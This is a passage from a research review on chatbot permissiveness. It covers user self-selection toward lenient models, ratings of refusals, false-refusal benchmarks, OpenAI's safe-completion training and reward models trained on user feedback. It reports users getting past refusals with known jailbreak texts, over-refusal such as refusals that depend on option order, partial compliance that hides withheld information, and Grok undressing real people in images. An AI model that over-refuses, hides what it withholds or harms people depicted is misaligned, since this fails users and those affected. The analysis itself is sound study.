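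The study covers some of the users OpenAI excluded by age, but applying its 15% to adults would be a mistake because role-play became less common with age even within the sample. Use as a tool increased with age.

### Conversations that people chose to share

For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude by searching the Internet Archive for links that users had created to make a conversation public. Unlike WildChat, this dataset comes from the companies' own products, and the users did not know that researchers would study their conversations.

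OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat and Detoxify flagged 4.1%, about half the rates the same tools found in WildChat. As with ShareGPT, the low rate probably reflects what people choose to share, and Yan and colleagues explain it the same way. WildChat's anonymity probably raises its rate, while ShareChat's publicity probably lowers its rate, so the rate in private use of these products may well lie between the two.

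In ShareChat, Grok had the highest share of flagged conversations, 11% to 13%, and Perplexity the lowest, about 3% to 4%. This would fit with users who want fewer limits gathering on Grok, but the flags cover insults and threats as well as sexual material. Grok is also built into the social network X and cites posts there more than any other source, so heated arguments may explain part of its rate. When individual messages are counted instead, Detoxify flagged Claude's users most often, at 5.6%, but that figure comes from only 946 conversations, less than 1% of the collection.

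### Which products the figures describe

Each source covers a particular kind of service, so its figures shouldn't be applied to another kind without accounting for differences in users.

| Source | Kind of product it can speak for | Whom it leaves out or underrepresents |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, on WildChat | A free, anonymous chatbot with few usage limits | People with no reason to look for such a site |
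| Hicke and Tomlinson, on Copilot | An assistant attached to a search engine | People who want long creative sessions |
| Chatterji and colleagues | A mainstream assistant with accounts | Minors and anyone who opted out, deleted their chats or was banned |
| Maheux and colleagues | General and companion apps used by supervised minors | Adults |
| Yan and colleagues | What users of five large chatbots are willing to publish | Private and embarrassing use |

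The evidence suggests that permissiveness-seeking users produce a small share of a mainstream assistant's traffic, probably a few percent at most. On an anonymous free service, a very small number of people can produce a much larger share. Role-play is a main purpose of companion apps, so their developers would see it constantly even if no user had come to escape another chatbot's refusals.

A general-purpose assistant that openly permits erotic content, like Birch, matters most to the feedback-loop worry. Grok is the nearest real case among these sources, but the only data on it comes from links that users made public. Knowing what share of Grok's private traffic is sexual, and how many people produce it, would test the second link much better than any figure from WildChat.

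## Do people choose a chatbot because it refuses less?

The feedback loop depends on people who dislike refusals preferring the chatbot that refuses less. Some people clearly seek out permissive chatbots, but it is harder to show that leniency changes who uses a general-purpose chatbot, because lenient products often also differ from strict ones in price, privacy and quality. In the public data, sexual requests were strikingly concentrated on one lenient model, but two other lenient models attracted barely more unsafe requests than the strict ones.

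### What would count as evidence

Researchers could offer the same public several models of different strictness and check whether borderline requests are more common on the lenient ones. They could also check whether a single chatbot's users change when its strictness does. LMSYS-Chat-1M is close to the first design, and WildChat's record of a model update in June 2023 is close to the second.

Sexual requests in a chatbot's logs can increase even if its users stay the same. Suppose a chatbot loosens its policy in June. In May it had 1,000 users, 50 of whom asked for erotic fiction. In July it has 1,200 users, 120 of whom ask for it. Perhaps the original 50 are still asking, and 70 of the 200 newcomers came for the same reason. Those 70 would be a case of self-selection. Or perhaps 50 more of the original users noticed that these requests now succeed, and only 20 of the newcomers ask. Those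 50 would be a case of adaptation, in which people change what they ask for because of how the chatbot behaves. July's totals would be the same in both cases.

Adaptation can only spread among existing users, while self-selection can keep bringing in new ones. A developer would need to know which is happening to predict how its log will change.

### Seven models on one website

The LMSYS site offered strict and lenient models at the same price and with the same anonymity, so comparing models there is cleaner than comparing WildChat with ChatGPT. For seven of the models, Zheng and colleagues counted the conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a user's message and the conversations in which it flagged a reply.

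| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | Share | With a flagged reply, per 100 with a flagged user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 22.8% | 95 |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 3.2% | 85 |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 4.9% | 69 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 2.3% | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 5.0% | 30 |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 78 | 3.5% | 23 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 2.8% | 6 |

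The last column is a rough measure of leniency, since people may have asked different models for different things. A separate test avoided this problem by giving several models the same 50 prompts. The moderation tool flagged 66% of replies from Vicuna-13B and 74% from Alpaca, two open models without safety training. The rate was 34% for the two OpenAI models and below 20% for Claude-2 and Llama-2.

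Vicuna-33B fits the self-selection explanation very well. It handled about 5% of the seven models' conversations but 26% of those with a flagged user message. Of its conversations with flagged replies, 93% involved sexual content.

Without Vicuna-33B, the pattern nearly disappears. Vicuna-13B and Alpaca together had a flagged share of 3.4%, compared with 3.1% for the four stricter models. GPT-4 had a higher share than either Vicuna-13B or Alpaca, perhaps because some visitors enjoyed testing the limits of a famous model. If leniency alone attracted people, all three lenient models should have clearly higher shares than the stricter ones.

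The site's default setting may explain why Vicuna-33B was different. The half a million conversations with Vicuna-13B suggest that most of its users had accepted the default. Visitors had to pick Vicuna-33B deliberately, unless the site assigned it to them at random. People who wanted erotic role-play may have found the two versions equally permissive and preferred the larger one because it wrote better. That would be self-selection for quality as well as permissiveness. It would also help to explain why Alpaca, another model that visitors had to pick, did not attract a similar crowd.

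Random assignment can't explain the gap. Visitors couldn't choose a lenient model in the site's anonymous mode, so this mode would make the models' flagged shares more alike. If half of Vicuna-33B's conversations had come from random assignment and 3% of those had been flagged, about 43% of the other half would have to be flagged to match the model's overall share.

Longer conversations could explain some of the difference. When a model complies, the conversation continues, and each further message gives the tool another chance to flag something. Conversations in the collection average two turns. If Vicuna-13B's were that long and each message carried the same independent risk, its 3.2% share would imply a risk of about 1.6% per message. To reach 22.8% through length alone, Vicuna-33B's conversations would need to average about sixteen user messages. Flagged messages tend to cluster in the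 same conversations, so length would probably explain even less.

A few heavy users are harder to rule out. If Vicuna-33B had matched the 3.4% share of the other two lenient models, it would have had roughly 1,000 conversations with a flagged user message, about 6,000 fewer than it had. WildChat's most prolific fiction writers held nearly 800 conversations each, so eight people with similar habits, or one person with a script, could have produced the whole excess. Zheng and colleagues note that their counts include duplicate and near-duplicate prompts.

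The published records include each conversation's text, model, language and moderation scores, but no user identifier. Outside researchers could therefore remove the repeated prompts and recalculate the shares, but they could not count the people involved. Even if there were only eight, they would still have chosen Vicuna-33B over two dozen other models. Self-selection by eight people would be weak evidence of how the public chooses a chatbot, but it could still matter a great deal to a developer who trained on the log.

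### When GPT-3.5 became stricter

If people choose a chatbot because it is lenient, some should leave when it becomes stricter. The June 2023 update changed GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind the busier of WildChat's two chatbots. Zhao and colleagues report that the rate of flagged replies dropped sharply at first and then kept falling.

The important figure for self-selection is the rate of unsafe messages from users. Zhao and colleagues discuss it only in comparison with the rate for the model's replies, which was higher than the users' rate before the update and lower afterward. Users evidently kept sending unsafe requests after the model became less willing to give unsafe replies, but the reversal alone doesn't show whether they sent fewer than before.

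If the share of users' messages that are sexual held steady, that would count against self-selection, at least over a few months. It would mean people who wanted sexual content kept coming and kept asking, perhaps because they had no better free option. A falling share would be harder to interpret, because refusals cut erotic conversations short. Suppose 100 people visit, and five of them want erotic stories. The other 95 send two messages each. If the model complies, the five send ten messages each, and 50 of the 240 messages (21%) are sexual. If it refuses, the five give up after two messages each, and 10 of the 200 messages (5%) are sexual. The share drops by three-quarters, even though the same 100 people visited.

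The mix of visitors may also have changed for reasons unrelated to refusals. The researchers suspended WildChat's GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 for budget reasons, and its users either left or moved to the GPT-3.5 chatbot within days of the update.

Researchers could run a better test on the same data by comparing the IP addresses that sent sexual requests to the GPT-3.5 chatbot in May and June with other addresses from those months. If the first group disappeared faster after the update, that would suggest people left because of refusals. If they stayed and asked for other things, that would suggest they adapted. Addresses change too often for this to work for every user, but the changes should affect both groups about equally.

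Some people responded to refusals by working around them. Zhao and colleagues counted seven well-known texts for getting past refusals, which came from at most 1,297 addresses, or 0.6% of the total. The most common one, intended for erotic stories, came from 211 addresses, which used it about 18 times each. These are some of the clearest permissiveness-seeking users in any public log. They were using a chatbot that often refused them, but people who can get around refusals have less reason to switch.

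### Do individuals change, or does the crowd?

Without such a test, the best evidence on how usage changes over time comes from the Bing Copilot study. To follow people from roughly their first conversation, Hicke and Tomlinson excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of 2024. They then compared how each remaining user's behavior changed from early to late in their history with how the whole user base's behavior changed between April and September.

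Across the user base, requests to generate text rose from 6.1% of conversations to 11.6%, while simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2%. Population-level changes were about three times as large as changes within individual users' histories, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

To find out where the shift came from, Hicke and Tomlinson grouped people who were active for one to four days by when they had started. Those who started later behaved differently from the beginning, in the same direction as the overall trend, so the shift came mainly from newcomers.

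This favors self-selection over adaptation. If people mostly keep making the kinds of requests they started with, a chatbot whose log shows a growing share of sexual requests has probably attracted new users with that interest. Existing users may also have changed their requests, but this evidence suggests they account for less of the growth.

The finding is limited because the study tracked purposes and subjects but didn't report how often individuals made sexual requests over time. It also wasn't designed to test a change in what Copilot refused, so users' habits may be stable only while the product is. And Copilot's newcomers could have differed from earlier users because AI was spreading to new groups of people, regardless of what Copilot did.

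Habits may also form too early for the study to observe the process. Hicke and Tomlinson cite work on WildChat by Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, who concluded that people settle into patterns of expression within their first three to five conversations. Someone whose first erotic request is refused might never make another, and would then look like someone who never wanted erotica. On a strict chatbot, some of the apparent stability could come from users adapting in the first week.

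### Leniency, price and privacy

In WildChat, permissiveness is easy to confuse with other attractions. The service ran on OpenAI's models, so some of its visitors may have come for the free, anonymous access. They may have cared more about asking without consequences than about having a model that always complied.

A developer that loosened its policy but kept accounts and payment might therefore attract fewer of these users than WildChat's figures suggest. Better evidence would come from a service where people have accounts and can choose between many models, such as OpenRouter, which gives users and app developers access to more than 300 through a single account.

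In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of OpenRouter traffic. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that went through open models, whose weights anyone can download. Programming came second, at 15% to 20%. The study, by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, attributes part of role-play's share to open models' looser content filters.

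Role-play also moved toward open models during 2025. Closed models such as Claude and GPT handled about 70% of role-play tokens in May and 42% by late autumn. Over the same period, the share rose from 22% to 43% for Western open models and from 8% to about 15% for Chinese ones.

That is what we would expect if people who want role-play prefer models that refuse less, but other explanations also fit. The role-play label includes adult content, role-playing games and creative dialogue, so an ordinary fantasy adventure counts. Aubakirova and colleagues could not read any prompts and relied on an automatic classifier, which labeled about 0.25% of them, from users who had agreed to share data in exchange for a discount. New open models also came out during the year, and developers had trained some of them specifically for dialogue and staying in character.

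Price is a serious alternative explanation because long role-plays use so many tokens. A chat app normally sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, a conversation of ten exchanges uses 27,500 tokens, and one of a hundred exchanges uses about 2.5 million. People who play long scenes would have good reason to look for a cheap model even if they never met a refusal. A role-play of a hundred exchanges also uses as many tokens as about 92 conversations of ten exchanges, so a small group of devoted players could account for much of the 52%.

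Token shares also can't show who caused a shift. Existing players may have switched to open models, new ones may have arrived, or a single popular role-play app may have switched models. In the last case, thousands of players would have changed models without choosing to.

FlowGPT, a site where users build and share customized chatbots, gives an idea of the demand. Creators can mark their chatbots as "not safe for work". *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 376 popular chatbots with that tag, created by 190 people. According to the site's own counters, the chatbots averaged about 70,000 conversations each, or some 26 million in total. The study excluded chatbots with fewer than 1,000 conversations, so this average is higher than it would be for all chatbots with the tag.

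These figures show that a large audience will use sexual chatbots when they are easy to find. They don't show whether people came to FlowGPT for them or discovered them after arriving, and the site wasn't designed for such material. Li and colleagues also found that some of the chatbots produced explicit content when users hadn't asked for it, so sexual replies in logs from a site like this are partly due to the people who built the chatbots.

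### Grok and OpenAI's adult mode

Grok is the best-known chatbot that a major company has marketed as having looser limits. If permissiveness-seeking users had gathered there, we would expect its users' messages to stand out as well as its replies. In the public links that Yan and colleagues collected, the replies stood out more. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.3% of Grok's replies and 2.9% of ChatGPT's, but only 4.0% of messages from Grok's users and 2.8% from ChatGPT's. It flagged 3.8% of messages from Gemini's users, nearly the same as for Grok's, although it flagged just 3.7% of Gemini's replies.

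On this evidence, Grok differs from its rivals more in how it answers than in what people ask it. The shared Grok conversations were shorter than ChatGPT's, averaging 3.7 exchanges against 5.3, so conversation length doesn't explain Grok's higher rate. But most erotic use probably doesn't appear in public links, so Grok's private users could be much further from the average than its public ones.

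On all five platforms, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Yan and colleagues interpret this as users eliciting the replies. The influence could also run the other way, with a chatbot turning a scene explicit and users responding with explicit messages. This is another reason why flagged messages on a lenient chatbot are not a reliable count of the people who came for its leniency.

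Thubron reports that X users flooded the platform with images that Grok had altered to undress people, including some minors. Grok is built into X, so many of these users may already have been there when its image tools became available. Their behavior shows what some people will do with a permissive tool close at hand, but it is little evidence of whether they would have changed services to get one. The episode also brought outside pressure against the feedback loop. Several regions banned the tool, which shut xAI out of part of its market, and the company had to introduce changes.

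OpenAI's adult mode would have been the best test of whether refusing less attracts people, because ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users and OpenAI kept detailed records. According to Republic World's *What Is ChatGPT’s ‘Erotic Mode’*, Altman first said that verified adults would get access to erotica from December 2025, and later briefings pointed to a dedicated mode in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI then put the mode on hold indefinitely, citing its focus on business products. Thubron adds that the plan had worried investors and some of the company's executives.

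OpenAI hasn't launched the mode, so there is no before-and-after comparison. The plan suggests that OpenAI expected demand for erotica, and the decision to shelve it suggests that the company didn't think that demand outweighed the drawbacks.

If OpenAI does launch the mode, it could first offer it to a random group of verified adults. Comparing their requests with those of verified adults still waiting for access would measure adaptation, since neither group would have joined because of the mode. Evidence of self-selection would come from who signed up or returned after the launch, and whether they wanted erotica more often than earlier users did.

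## How do users judge a refusal, and when are they right to object?

Users' feedback does count against refusals, as the third step of the chain requires. People rate refusals far below answers, even when the refusal is warranted. Some of this dislike is deserved, because chatbots refuse harmless requests, often curtly. But users rate these refusals almost the same as correct ones.

### An experiment with assigned motives

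To find out what drives people's reactions, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to judge eight chatbot responses each. The questions sounded innocent, such as a request for classic jokes, but participants had to adopt a motive for each one. In the benign version of the joke request, they were a humorist collecting jokes for a coffee-table book, and in the malicious version, they wanted jokes that could be used to offend certain groups.

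GPT-4o had written five responses to each question in advance:

- a full answer
- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a redirection, which declines but offers related information
- partial compliance, which gives vague general information and never mentions that anything is missing

Each participant saw four full answers and one of each other type of response. In one group, requests with benign motives got the full answers and requests with malicious motives got the refusals. The other group saw the reverse. Participants rated each response on several scales from 1 to 7. The satisfaction averages below are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

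| Response | Benign motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

People told to imagine a malicious purpose were still much happier with a full answer than with any refusal. They were only 0.7 points more forgiving of a flat refusal than people with a benign purpose, while partial compliance improved ratings by about two points over a flat refusal.

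Zheng, Hu and colleagues conclude from their regression that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with benign ones. But their model also contains a separate penalty for responses that did not suit the motive, which in this design applied to every refusal of a benign request and to no refusal of a malicious one. When that penalty is counted, people with benign motives reacted more negatively to flat refusals and to refusals with a reason, and there is no difference between the groups for partial compliance.

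Participants also rated how ethically appropriate each response was. The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in these ratings (eta squared = 0.219), and the motive accounted for almost none (0.0004).

That comparison understates how much people cared about the motive. A malicious motive should make a full answer look worse and a refusal look better, and these effects largely cancel out in an average. A fairer measure is whether the response suited the motive, and this had an eta squared of 0.013. The type of response still explained about seventeen times as much variance.

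Partial compliance can mislead users in a way the ratings don't capture. Participants considered it slightly more transparent than a refusal with a reason, although it was the only response designed to hide that the chatbot was holding something back. Someone who asks about a health risk and gets a vague reply may believe they have the whole answer. A developer who optimized for satisfaction alone could end up with a chatbot that refuses just as often without telling users.

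The experiment probably understates how much motives matter. Zheng, Hu and colleagues could not check whether participants stayed in their roles, and a person pretending to want offensive jokes has little at stake. Each exchange was also just one question and one prepared reply, whereas real users can argue, rephrase or leave.

### When the chatbot says it doesn't know

Chatbots sometimes refuse because they lack information, not because of a policy. Users might be expected to accept these refusals more easily, since they imply no criticism of the user. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested such refusals on 599 Americans. Each participant read 18 factual questions with AI responses, some correct and some false. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the responses were refusals. In some groups, the refusals explained that the system had not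 found enough relevant information or had found conflicting information.

Users rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two refusals. With four refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Explanations therefore help most when a chatbot rarely refuses, but even then users remain dissatisfied.

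Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones. When a system refused some questions, they also did not see its remaining answers as more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

Participants gave higher satisfaction ratings to a confident falsehood than to "I don't know", which is a warning for anyone who trains a chatbot on such ratings. But these refusals were not good examples of honesty, because every question had a correct answer and the researchers had chosen at random which ones the system would decline. Participants who suspected that a competent chatbot could have answered were right.

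### Votes when one model refuses

On Chatbot Arena, visitors see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied nearly 50,000 of these comparisons, each based on a single prompt. He labeled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier that separates ethical refusals from technical ones, in which the model lacks an ability or necessary information.

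| Type of response | Share of votes won, all opponents | Share won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers win less than half the time because voters can also declare a tie. Ethical refusals win half as often as technical ones, which fits the idea that people resent being judged more than a machine's limits. But the two kinds of refusal respond to different prompts. Usually neither model can answer a question about live sports scores, while one model may refuse a request for a violent story and the other may write a vivid one. Part of the gap could therefore come from what the other model offered.

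The experiments don't settle whether users' objections depend on the reason for a refusal. Nahar and colleagues' unexplained refusals were technical, yet they scored lower than the flat refusals in *Let Them Down Easy!* relative to each study's scale. The questions differed too much for a direct comparison, but the scores suggest that users object mainly to not getting an answer, whatever the reason.

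Pasch found that refusals fared better with voters when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one about illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the user's request. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that users in earlier studies generally preferred refusals with explanations and alternatives.

The Arena also exaggerates the problem in one respect, because its visitors see a refusal next to another model's answer, while a person using one chatbot may never learn what a more lenient model would have written. Rare refusals have only a modest effect on a model's overall standing. For example, a model that wins 36% of votes with normal answers and 8% with ethical refusals would win 34.6% overall if it refused one prompt in twenty.

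Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used the same kind of votes to estimate how refusals affect competition between models. They found that proprietary models give better answers but refuse more, which allows weaker open models to compete for risky prompts because some users will accept a worse answer over a refusal.

### Do people leave after a refusal?

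Few users click thumbs-down, so developers also look at whether people keep talking. The simplest approach is to compare conversations that contain a refusal with those that don't. This could overstate how often refusals cause users to leave, because people who make risky requests may be quicker to leave anyway.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses the randomness in chatbots' responses to separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of the request. The same model can refuse a request in one conversation and grant a nearly identical one in another. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, for example, two people sent Vicuna-13B exactly the same request for a violent speech by a gangster. The model refused one person, who left, and answered the other, who sent another message. Kireyev estimates the effect of refusal by comparing how often people continue after each kind of response across many such conversations.

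Kireyev applied this to risky English prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. He could estimate the effect precisely for 13 combinations of a model and a group of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six, he found no clear effect. The simple comparison was badly misleading for some models. For Koala-13B, an open model, it showed a 21-point drop after refusals, while the adjusted estimate was a 3-point drop and the true effect might be zero.

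The penalty for refusing shrank across three versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 points for the March 2023 version to 13.4 for November 2023 and 9.8 for January 2024. Wording also seemed to matter. For the November version, the penalty was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones. This is consistent with the experiments on tone and explanation, although the short and long refusals may have been responses to different kinds of prompts.

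The number of users a model loses after a refusal can also depend on who they are. For GPT-4o, the loss was 7.6 points in ordinary WildChat traffic but only 2.9 points in a sample selected for risky prompts. People who often make borderline requests may be used to refusals and know that another attempt might work.

GPT-3.5-Turbo users in a similar risky sample were, if anything, more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Kireyev found that 41% of their next messages were empty, which made the model try again. Of the rest, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. Much of the extra activity came from the same people returning repeatedly. Counting each follow-up message as a sign of satisfaction would therefore wrongly suggest that these users liked being refused.

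A refusal can therefore reduce engagement in one group and increase it in another, while both groups dislike it. Kireyev also warns against applying his figures to consumer products, because the visitors to both research sites were unusually interested in testing chatbots. He measured only the next message, so his data can't show whether anyone gave up on the chatbot for good.

### Counting false refusals

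Users have the strongest grounds for complaint when a chatbot refuses a harmless request (a false refusal), because it has failed by its developer's own standards. Researchers measure how often this happens by sending a model a benchmark of harmless requests, including some that merely sound dangerous, and counting the refusals.

A benchmark's creators usually decide for themselves what counts as harmless, so the false refusal rate they report only approximates the rate under any one developer's policy.

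It can also be hard to tell whether a response is a refusal. Some researchers search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared this method with the judgment of two other language models. The phrase search gave GPT-5 mini a higher refusal rate than the judges did (32.8% against 20.9%) because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. It gave Claude Opus 5 a lower rate (7.0% against 11.5%) because that model declines in a more conversational way.

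Human labelers also disagree. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) had three people label responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a widely used benchmark of false refusals. Pairs of labelers agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of the responses. The difficult cases included responses that complied only in part, the type that users in *Let Them Down Easy!* found least objectionable.

According to the *Door-in-the-Face* study, the older benchmarks had become too easy for many leading models by 2026, but false refusals had not disappeared. The study's larger collection had 7,664 harmless, controversial and harmful prompts. A separate filter blocked 794 of them before Claude Opus 5 had finished responding, and 517 of those were labeled harmless. The model itself wrote another 790 refusals, so about half of what a user would experience as Claude refusing came from the filter.

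Wording can trigger refusals too. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave models a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many of these questions that the researchers left it out of their analysis. In a task about autonomy, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain option came first. The older Claude Opus 5 refused none of the questions. The order of two options doesn't affect whether a request is harmful, so a user would be right to find these refusals absurd.

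Some benchmarks reward permissiveness directly. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) introduced RefusalBench, a set of 166 prompts from 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. A model scores higher the less it refuses, except in three categories, including suicide and self-harm, where refusing earns points. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, Grok 4 scored 51.3 and GPT-5 scored 11.3.

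These scores confirm that developers' choices differ widely, and Grok's score fits its reputation. They don't show that GPT-5 refuses too much, since many of the refusals that lower its score may be correct under OpenAI's policy. A developer who treated RefusalBench as a measure of false refusals would reward a model for dropping correct refusals as well as false ones.

### Should a chatbot write erotica and crude jokes?

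A refusal can correctly follow a policy that is itself too strict. Users then have a complaint against the company's rules rather than the model's application of them. Erotic fiction and crude humor are the main examples, because many adults enjoy them legally elsewhere.

The case for allowing explicit fiction and crude jokes starts with adults' freedom to read and write what they like. An explicit scene between two invented adults harms neither character, and bookshops sell many novels that contain such scenes. Crude jokes are often part of satire, or of the way friends and members of a mocked group talk among themselves. A filter that looks for sexual language may also stop material it wasn't meant to block, such as a novelist's love scene, a question about sexual health or a memoir of abuse.

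Strictness may also send some of a careful company's users to models with fewer safeguards against material that nearly everyone would refuse, since Kireyev and Vitorino found that weaker open models win on risky prompts. The company then loses the chance to notice when one of those users is in trouble.

Minors are the most obvious problem, since Maheux and colleagues found that some already use AI apps for sexual role-play. A company can check ages, as OpenAI planned to do for its adult mode, but checks sometimes fail. If 10 million people applied for an adult mode, 5% of them were minors, and the check caught 95% of those minors, it would still admit 25,000. Stricter checks would admit fewer but would also require more documents from adults, some of whom would rather not link their identity to erotica.

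Refusals can also protect real people outside the conversation. A sexual story about a classmate or colleague can humiliate that person, and Grok did this to people on a large scale when it altered images to undress them. The user may be delighted with the result and give it a thumbs-up, but the person depicted can't rate it, so user feedback doesn't capture the harm.

Dependence is harder to assess because it builds up over months. A lonely person might come to prefer a chatbot that never says no over partners who sometimes do, and a company that earns money from long conversations has little reason to discourage this. Kireyev cites work by De Freitas and colleagues, who found that emotionally manipulative replies to a user's goodbye made people stay longer on companion apps. This shows that products can exploit attachment, but not that erotic content creates it, and a chatbot that refused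 all erotica could use the same tactics.

Other uses look harmless one at a time. One insulting joke about a politician is satire, but sending three hundred variations to a private person is harassment. In the experiment by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, the same request for classic jokes could come from a humorist or from somebody who wanted to degrade a group, and no chatbot could tell which from the request alone. A blanket rule for such requests would either turn away the humorists or help the harassers.

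The objections about minors and real people justify conditions on sexual content more than a ban. A service can require proof of age and decline sexual material about identifiable people while still writing it about invented adults. Harassment is easier to detect from an account's pattern of use than from any single request. Limiting session length would address dependence more directly than refusing a particular scene.

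An adult therefore has a reasonable complaint if an age-checked service refuses to write an erotic story about invented characters, but not if it refuses to write one about a coworker. This judgment could change if good evidence showed that erotic chatbots harm many adults over time. The usage studies discussed earlier counted sexual conversations but didn't follow adults to see how they fared.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

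Part of the conflict comes from treating each request as something to grant or refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The older method trained the model to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. The new method rewards the most helpful answer that stays within OpenAI's policy.

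The method trains the model to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly. For restricted topics, it gives general information and leaves out the dangerous detail. When even that would break the policy, it declines, gives a brief reason and offers constructive alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response with a simple formula:

reward = helpfulness × safety

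Both scores run from 0 to 1. A response can score points for helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by supporting the user's underlying goals in another way. Invented scores for a restricted request illustrate the formula.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer that seriously breaks the policy | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
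| Full answer with a minor violation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the developer added the two scores instead, the seriously unsafe answer would get 1.0 and the flat refusal 1.1, so a slightly greater weight on helpfulness would make the unsafe answer score higher. Multiplication prevents that, because a safety score of zero makes the total zero however helpful the answer is. But it still leaves some incentive to break the rules. In the last row, the minor violation scores higher than the best safe response, so much depends on how far small breaches lower the safety score.

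OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT's traffic, covering illicit activity (more than half of the prompts), erotic content, hate speech and private information. A controlled comparison used two models that were similar except for their safety training. The model trained with the new method gave safer answers to ambiguous requests and about equally safe answers to clearly benign or malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious requests also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness than the other model's, on a scale from 1 to 4.

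That last gain is partly built into the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score. A separate test with human reviewers is more convincing. The reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Training method | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
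| Released models | Refusals (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | Safe completions (GPT-5) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled result is better evidence for the method than the comparison between o3 and GPT-5, because those models also differ in many other ways. OpenAI did all of the testing, and the human reviewers did not judge erotic or hateful prompts, so we know less about how people would rate the method on those requests, which matter most here.

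Yuan and colleagues also changed the policy on illicit behavior from prohibiting advice or instructions for wrongdoing to prohibiting responses that would make harm materially easier. Some refusals that were correct under the old policy became false refusals under the new one, as would have happened with the adult mode.

Safe completions can't settle whether a chatbot should write erotica, because the safety score still depends on the company's policy. They might soften the refusal, though. A model could write a love scene that stops before it becomes explicit and include a note that it stopped there. Someone who wanted explicit material would still be disappointed.

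They also make permissiveness harder to track over time. A model trained this way produces fewer flat refusals even if its policy hasn't changed. Counting refusals would therefore make it look more lenient, although the chatbot might be withholding the same material.

### What a thumbs-down leaves out

Users may give a refusal a low rating for several reasons. The chatbot may have refused something that its policy allows, or followed a policy that the user considers prudish. It may have rightly declined a harmful request and annoyed the user. In other cases, the user might have accepted the refusal if the chatbot had given a reason.

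Suppose a developer collects 1,000 refusals, 900 correct and 100 false. In the experiment by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, flat refusals scored low for both motives and slightly lower for the benign one, so assume that users give a thumbs-down to 80% of the correct refusals and 90% of the false ones. The developer receives 810 complaints, 720 about correct refusals and 90 about false ones. About 11% of the refusals that drew complaints are false, compared with 10% of all refusals.

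If the developer uses those complaints as a training signal, eight out of nine will discourage refusals that the policy requires. They are more useful as a list of cases to review. A reviewer who checked all 810 against the policy would find 90 of the 100 false refusals and could correct those without weakening the rest. The reviewer would also have to record how each refusal was worded, since a correct refusal that offended people with its tone needs a rewrite. A reward model given only the thumbs-down can't distinguish that case from a request the chatbot should have granted.

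## Does a reward model trained on user feedback learn to penalize refusals?

A reward model trained on users' reactions can learn to score refusals below compliant answers, even when refusing is correct. The best evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who trained a reward model called WildReward on what WildChat users typed after each reply. When the training data included a few hundred complaints about correct refusals, the model favored the refusal in 28.5% of the test pairs where refusing was right. After the researchers corrected those complaints, it did so in 90.4%. They didn't test whether a small group of users caused the effect, or whether a chatbot trained with the biased model would refuse less.

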